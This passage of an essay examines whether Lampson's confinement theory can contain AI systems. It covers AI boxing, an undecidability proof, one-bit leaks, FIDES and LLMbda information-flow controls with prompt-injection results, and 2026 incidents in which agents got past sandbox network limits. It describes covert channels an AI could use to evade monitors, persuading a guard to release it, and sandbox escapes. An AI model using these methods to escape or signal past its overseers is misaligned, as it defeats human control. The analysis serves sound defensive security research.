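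- **Heavy** containment has to be secure for strong theoretical reasons, even against a superintelligence. Examples are a few yes-or-no answers, securely shuffled before anyone sees them, and running the whole AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it.

Babcock and colleagues expect developers in a race to reject heavy containment because using it would make them fall behind. Lampson faced a similar choice when he found that enforcement might be burdensome, and he suggested tolerating a leak of known size. The container grades rank measures mostly by their burden on the developer, so a team that chooses medium containment knows roughly how large that burden will be but has no estimate of how much could leak.

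Neither the guidelines, with 69 references, nor the first version of the 2016 paper, with 15, cites Lampson. Both cite Yampolskiy, and the guidelines credit him with defining the problem "from the computer science point of view", so Lampson's influence here is second-hand. The guidelines call for research into the "information theoretic limits" of safe communication with an AGI, but do not cite Lipner, Kemmerer, or Goguen and Meseguer. They also say that "essentially no work" had been done on preventing an AGI from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet. That may be fair for AGI in particular, but it leaves out the four decades computer scientists had spent on confining hostile programs.

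The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) cited covert channels as a precedent for working on AGI safety early, since researchers had studied them successfully decades before anyone saw them in the wild. The example supports starting early, but it gives less reason to expect the work to be finished in time, because Spectre surprised processor designers 45 years after Lampson's note.

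### From leaked secrets to dangerous answers

Lampson concentrated on leaks and set aside the risk that a service does its job badly. Writers on AI boxing worry mostly about that second risk, specifically that an AI's answer will harm whoever believes it. Lampson set the risk aside because a wrong result leaves evidence for a claim, but this reasoning applies poorly to AI boxing. An operator whom an AI has persuaded to release it may discover the mistake too late, and has nobody to claim against.

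The legitimate channel therefore becomes the main danger. In the tax example, it leaks because the bill also goes to the owner, while the return itself poses no confinement problem. With an AI box, there may be no outside owner, and the danger is in how the answer affects its intended reader. Armstrong gave an extreme example in a 2010 blog post, *The AI in a Box Boxes You*. His AI tells its guard that it will create millions of conscious copies of him and torture them unless he lets it out, then asks how sure he is that he is not one of the copies. Blocking every covert channel would not stop this threat, because the AI needs only a text window and a guard who reads it.

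Lampson's masking rule is no longer practical for an AI either. A customer can determine a bill in advance, but anyone who could determine the AI's answer in advance would not need the AI. Yampolskiy's multiple-choice protocol keeps part of the rule, because people write every possible answer and the AI only chooses among them.

Limiting the number of bits does make persuasion harder. At 1.58 bits an answer, the 3,000-character page would take more than 15,000 answers. The reader would also have to know how to decode them, and a guard, unlike the service's owner in Lampson's note, has no reason to have agreed on a code with the AI. Babcock also suggests rating an output as safer if the AI has less direct control over it, or has optimized it for a known goal other than persuasion. He considers publishing an output much riskier than showing it to the developers.

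Covert channels still matter, but they may now reach people who do not know they are receiving anything. Babcock and colleagues mention an AI that shapes its computation so that a message appears in a graph of its power use, or that hides a message in the images it produces. The first method is close to Lampson's load channel. The message might reach someone with no training, who could help the AI by doing something that looks innocent, such as plugging something in.

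In AI boxing, information going into the box is also a hazard. Lampson's customer has to disclose his salary because the service needs it to calculate his tax. Babcock and colleagues would keep an AGI away from books on psychology and negotiation, manuals for its own hardware, and personal details of the researchers, all of which could help it plan an attack. They admit that this conflicts with value learning, another safety method, because an AI needs information about people's preferences to learn what they want and could use the same information to manipulate them.

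A strict limit on output also does little to reduce the harm a single answer can do. Suppose the operators of a power grid ask a boxed AI whether a new control program is safe to install. A false "yes" fits within any limit that allows an answer. Yampolskiy's safe questions are meant for cases like this, since the operators' own engineers could in principle check the program. But checking it would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and without the check the operators would be trusting the AI.

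## Whether Lampson's approach holds when the confined program is an AI agent

On paper, Lampson's rules cover an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as search, email or bank transfers. The broadest reason to doubt this comes from computability theory.

### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can contain every possible superintelligence. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can answer this question for every program and every input.

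They describe the AI as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input. Containing it requires two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people, and Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and otherwise allows it. The proof shows that Harm cannot exist:

1. Suppose Harm always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then does something that harms people.
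3. T only computes and cannot affect the world, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program and that its language includes at least one harmful operation.

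The proof is valid, but its Control function has to do more than Lampson asked of a supervisor. It must decide before the program starts, and it must allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. Lampson treated confinement as a constraint on a program while it runs. His supervisor could let HaltHarm start and block the harmful step if the program reached it, without knowing whether T halts. If T runs forever, the customer has a stuck program, which Lampson was willing to accept.

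Step 3 even depends on a kind of confinement. T can run safely because, as Alfonseca and colleagues put it, a Turing machine is isolated from the external world.

The supervisor must still recognize the harmful step. In HaltHarm that is easy, because the step is a separate instruction. It is much harder when the AI's only action is to answer a question and the harm depends on what the reader does next. To let through all the harmless answers and no others, the supervisor would again have to predict consequences, and the theorem applies to that task. The undecidability argument is therefore a poor objection to Lampson's rules against leaks, but it is a good reason to doubt that an Oracle's answers can be filtered perfectly.

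Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate method might work with a small error rate. They think formal verification suits only highly restricted programs, not a machine that takes in the state of the world. But the seL4 proof verifies the kernel, and it holds for any program running on top, including a hostile one, without analysing that program.

### When one bit is enough

Schroeder de Witt disputes the inference that a small leak can do only a little harm, though he does not deny that a supervisor can limit how much leaks.

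In his version of Lampson's problem, the service and its owner are both strategic. Each can reason about what the other would find useful, and they share enough background knowledge to settle on the same signal without agreeing on it beforehand. Because the billing routine is proprietary, the customer cannot compute the bill herself and can check only that the amount looks plausible. She therefore cannot use masking and has to rely on a capacity limit.

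Suppose a customer gives the service her one-megabyte medical record, which is 8 million bits, to work out which costs are tax-deductible. She accepts only two prices, $10 and $11, so the bill carries one bit. If the service charges $11 when the record contains a certain diagnosis and $10 when it does not, the service's owner learns the fact she most wanted to hide. If the price instead showed only whether the record has an even number of pages, it would do her no harm.

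Schroeder de Witt says that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer the damaging fact. That is true of a faulty program but not of one written to steal. A human author who wants the diagnosis can decide in advance how to encode it, as Lampson's author did with the salary. An AI agent can also make that choice after reading the record. It might find something damaging that nobody had anticipated, and an owner who reasons the same way might guess what the price means. Experiments suggest that language models can already, to some extent, hide messages and converge on shared conventions.

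According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity limit still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to single out the same damaging fact;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to report it.

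The entropy condition can be very strict. A yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p has entropy H(p). If half of all customers have the diagnosis, reporting whether a customer has it takes one bit. If one in a hundred has it, H(0.01) is only about 0.08 bits, so the rarer diagnosis needs a tighter limit.

The limit also has to cover the whole exchange, because leaks from repeated readings add up. In the invented load channel, one reading carries about 0.007 bits and would raise the owner's estimated probability that the customer has the rare diagnosis from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Ten seconds of repeated readings would raise it above 90 per cent. Schroeder de Witt agrees that ordinary capacity limits often work when serious harm requires leaking many bits, as with a long customer list.

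One objection is that this is not new, because quantitative information-flow theory already weights its measurements of leaks by what the receiver can do with the information. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this but replies that in those models the analyst decides beforehand what each fact is worth, whereas strategic agents choose for themselves. An analyst could assume that the agents will make the most harmful choice, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

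Even in the worst case, limiting the number of leaked bits gives some protection. One bit can at most double the owner's chance of guessing a secret correctly, because an owner who never saw the bill could guess which of two prices it showed by tossing a coin, and would be right half the time. Doubling the chance of guessing a 256-bit encryption key makes no practical difference, but if the secret is whether a customer has a diagnosis that half of all customers have, doubling takes the owner from even odds to certainty.

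Another objection is that better AI also helps the overseer. Schroeder de Witt replies that it mostly improves monitoring, probing and capacity reduction, and that agents can counter all three by disguising messages, authenticating each other so that an overseer cannot pose as a partner, and using whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact.

This reply is convincing about monitoring but less so about masking. The customer in his example lacks the skill to compute or check her own bill. A capable AI of her own might let her do both, and the bill would then reveal only what she chose. He also points out that nobody can fully specify how a learned agent will behave, but Lampson relied on certifying only the supervisor, not the service, and the supervisor can still be ordinary code.

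### Labels on an agent's data

An agent with an email account does not need a subtle code, since it can email the diagnosis to the owner. Engineers have therefore concentrated on ordinary tools such as email. Their main method is information-flow control. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this as governing where data may go after an agent has received access to it. Lampson's problem also starts after the program has received access to the data.

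*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. The paper mainly addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of the emails tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

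FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Ordinary code outside the model then checks each tool call before it runs:

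- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the request.
- It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

These rules resemble the security levels that Lipner proposed in 1975, and they have a similar drawback. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output, so a single untrusted email makes everything the agent produces afterwards untrusted. FIDES reduces this problem by storing such data in variables. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the task requires a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the data and puts the result in another variable.

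Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
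|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The checks provide the security but make the agent less useful, and the variables recover some of that usefulness. FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model. Both models are now old, so the loss of usefulness may well have shrunk since.

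Costa and colleagues trust the model and distrust the data it reads, whereas Lampson distrusted the program itself. A hostile model would face the same checks but could better exploit their gaps. FIDES guarantees only "explicit secrecy", which covers data the agent passes along directly. It does not cover what an observer can infer from the order or timing of tool calls or the length of network packets. An agent that had read the diagnosis could signal "yes" by refreshing a public news page and "no" by doing nothing, without sending any data, much as Lampson's service signalled with file locks. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would more or less forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

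FIDES can also relax its rules for a yes-or-no answer, on the grounds that one bit is of little use for injecting instructions or leaking data. This is plausible for instructions, which need more than one bit, but the diagnosis example undermines it for leaks. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the FIDES agent they tested.

### A noninterference theorem for agents

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) aim to cover indirect leaks as well. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, after finding leaks in CaMeL, an earlier system that also labels data.

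In one of these leaks, a program has to hide whether a bank balance is above some threshold. It sets a public flag to "rich" and changes the flag only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret decision leads the program to change it. When the balance is high, the program never changes the flag, so the flag stays public and reveals that the balance is above the threshold. LLMbda stops a run that tries to change public state after a secret decision. An agent can still consult a secret in a side conversation and then return to the main one, as long as what it learned keeps its secret label.

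A language model's answers are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting situations that differ only in the secret, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of each result an observer might see. Let d(μ) and d(ν) be the probabilities that the run never produces a result. Noninterference in the strict sense would require μ and ν to be equal. Garby and colleagues prove a weaker property, which implies that

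Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2

where Δ is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the agent always finishes, the right-hand side is zero and the results reveal nothing about the secret. If it gets stuck 10 per cent of the time when the diagnosis is "yes" and never when it is "no", the results can differ by at most 0.05.

The theorem applies to every program in the language, including code the model writes during a run, and does not assume the model is honest. Lean, a proof checker, verified it for the same interpreter that calls the model. The theorem comes much closer than FIDES to covering the hostile service Lampson described.

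However, the theorem permits a leak through stopping by design. A service that gets stuck whenever the diagnosis is "yes" sends one bit to anyone waiting for a reply, which is enough to reveal the diagnosis. CaMeL restarted blocked programs in a loop that its labels did not cover, so an attacker could repeat the leak and extract a whole secret one bit at a time. LLMbda's model also has no clock, so, like the seL4 proof, it does not cover timing leaks. The model treats tools and data sources as part of the program, and somebody still has to label them correctly.

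Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Without attacks, the agent completed 65 to 75 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, compared with 37.5 per cent for CaMeL with its policy checks on. In both successful attacks, the agent had been asked to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's own plan had relabelled the file's contents as trusted. When Garby and colleagues stopped the agent from relabelling data, the labels blocked this attack, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

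AgentDojo tests whether attacks can make an agent do something forbidden, such as paying the attacker. It does not measure how much a willing agent could leak through stopping, timing or the order of its actions, so even a perfect score would provide little information about covert channels.

### Incidents and sandbox tests in 2026

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest models after an agent got past the network limits of its test environment. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the agent was working on a search task on September 20 when it used a gap in the network filtering to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes.

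This was mainly an access failure. The agent reached a service that the rules should have blocked, and OpenAI responded by blocking the path at two layers. The incident illustrates Lampson's worry about incomplete lists, since the designers had missed a way out. But the agent seems to have been looking for information, and the reports do not describe it passing a secret to anyone. Yampolskiy's definition, which restricts information in both directions, fits the incident better than Lampson's. The quick alarm is also weak evidence that a covert channel would be caught, since covert channels are harder to notice.

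Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more access failures, with a simpler cause. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A leak through timing or system load would leave no such signs, so the search could not have ruled one out.

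Anthropic has also tested whether its models try to escape from a sandbox. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape in controlled tests.

Whether a model can escape from a sandbox again depends on its access. Reducing its tendency to escape is useful, but Lampson wanted confinement to work however the program behaves. If a model escaped in 3 per cent of scenarios, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of escaping at least once in a hundred independent scenarios. A model that never tried to escape could still send signals through the files it was allowed to read.

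Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that OpenAI ended internet access during frontier training after the September incident. That change does not close paths between programs inside the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) lists communication across isolated tasks among the things the company's own models found when they attacked the new defenses. This is the closest of these cases to Lampson's problem, because two isolated tasks that can communicate are in the same position as his service and its owner. Whether the path counts as a storage channel or a covert one depends on what the tasks shared. Someone could measure the path's capacity by giving a secret to one task and counting how much of it the other recovers, much as Mullen did on Multics.
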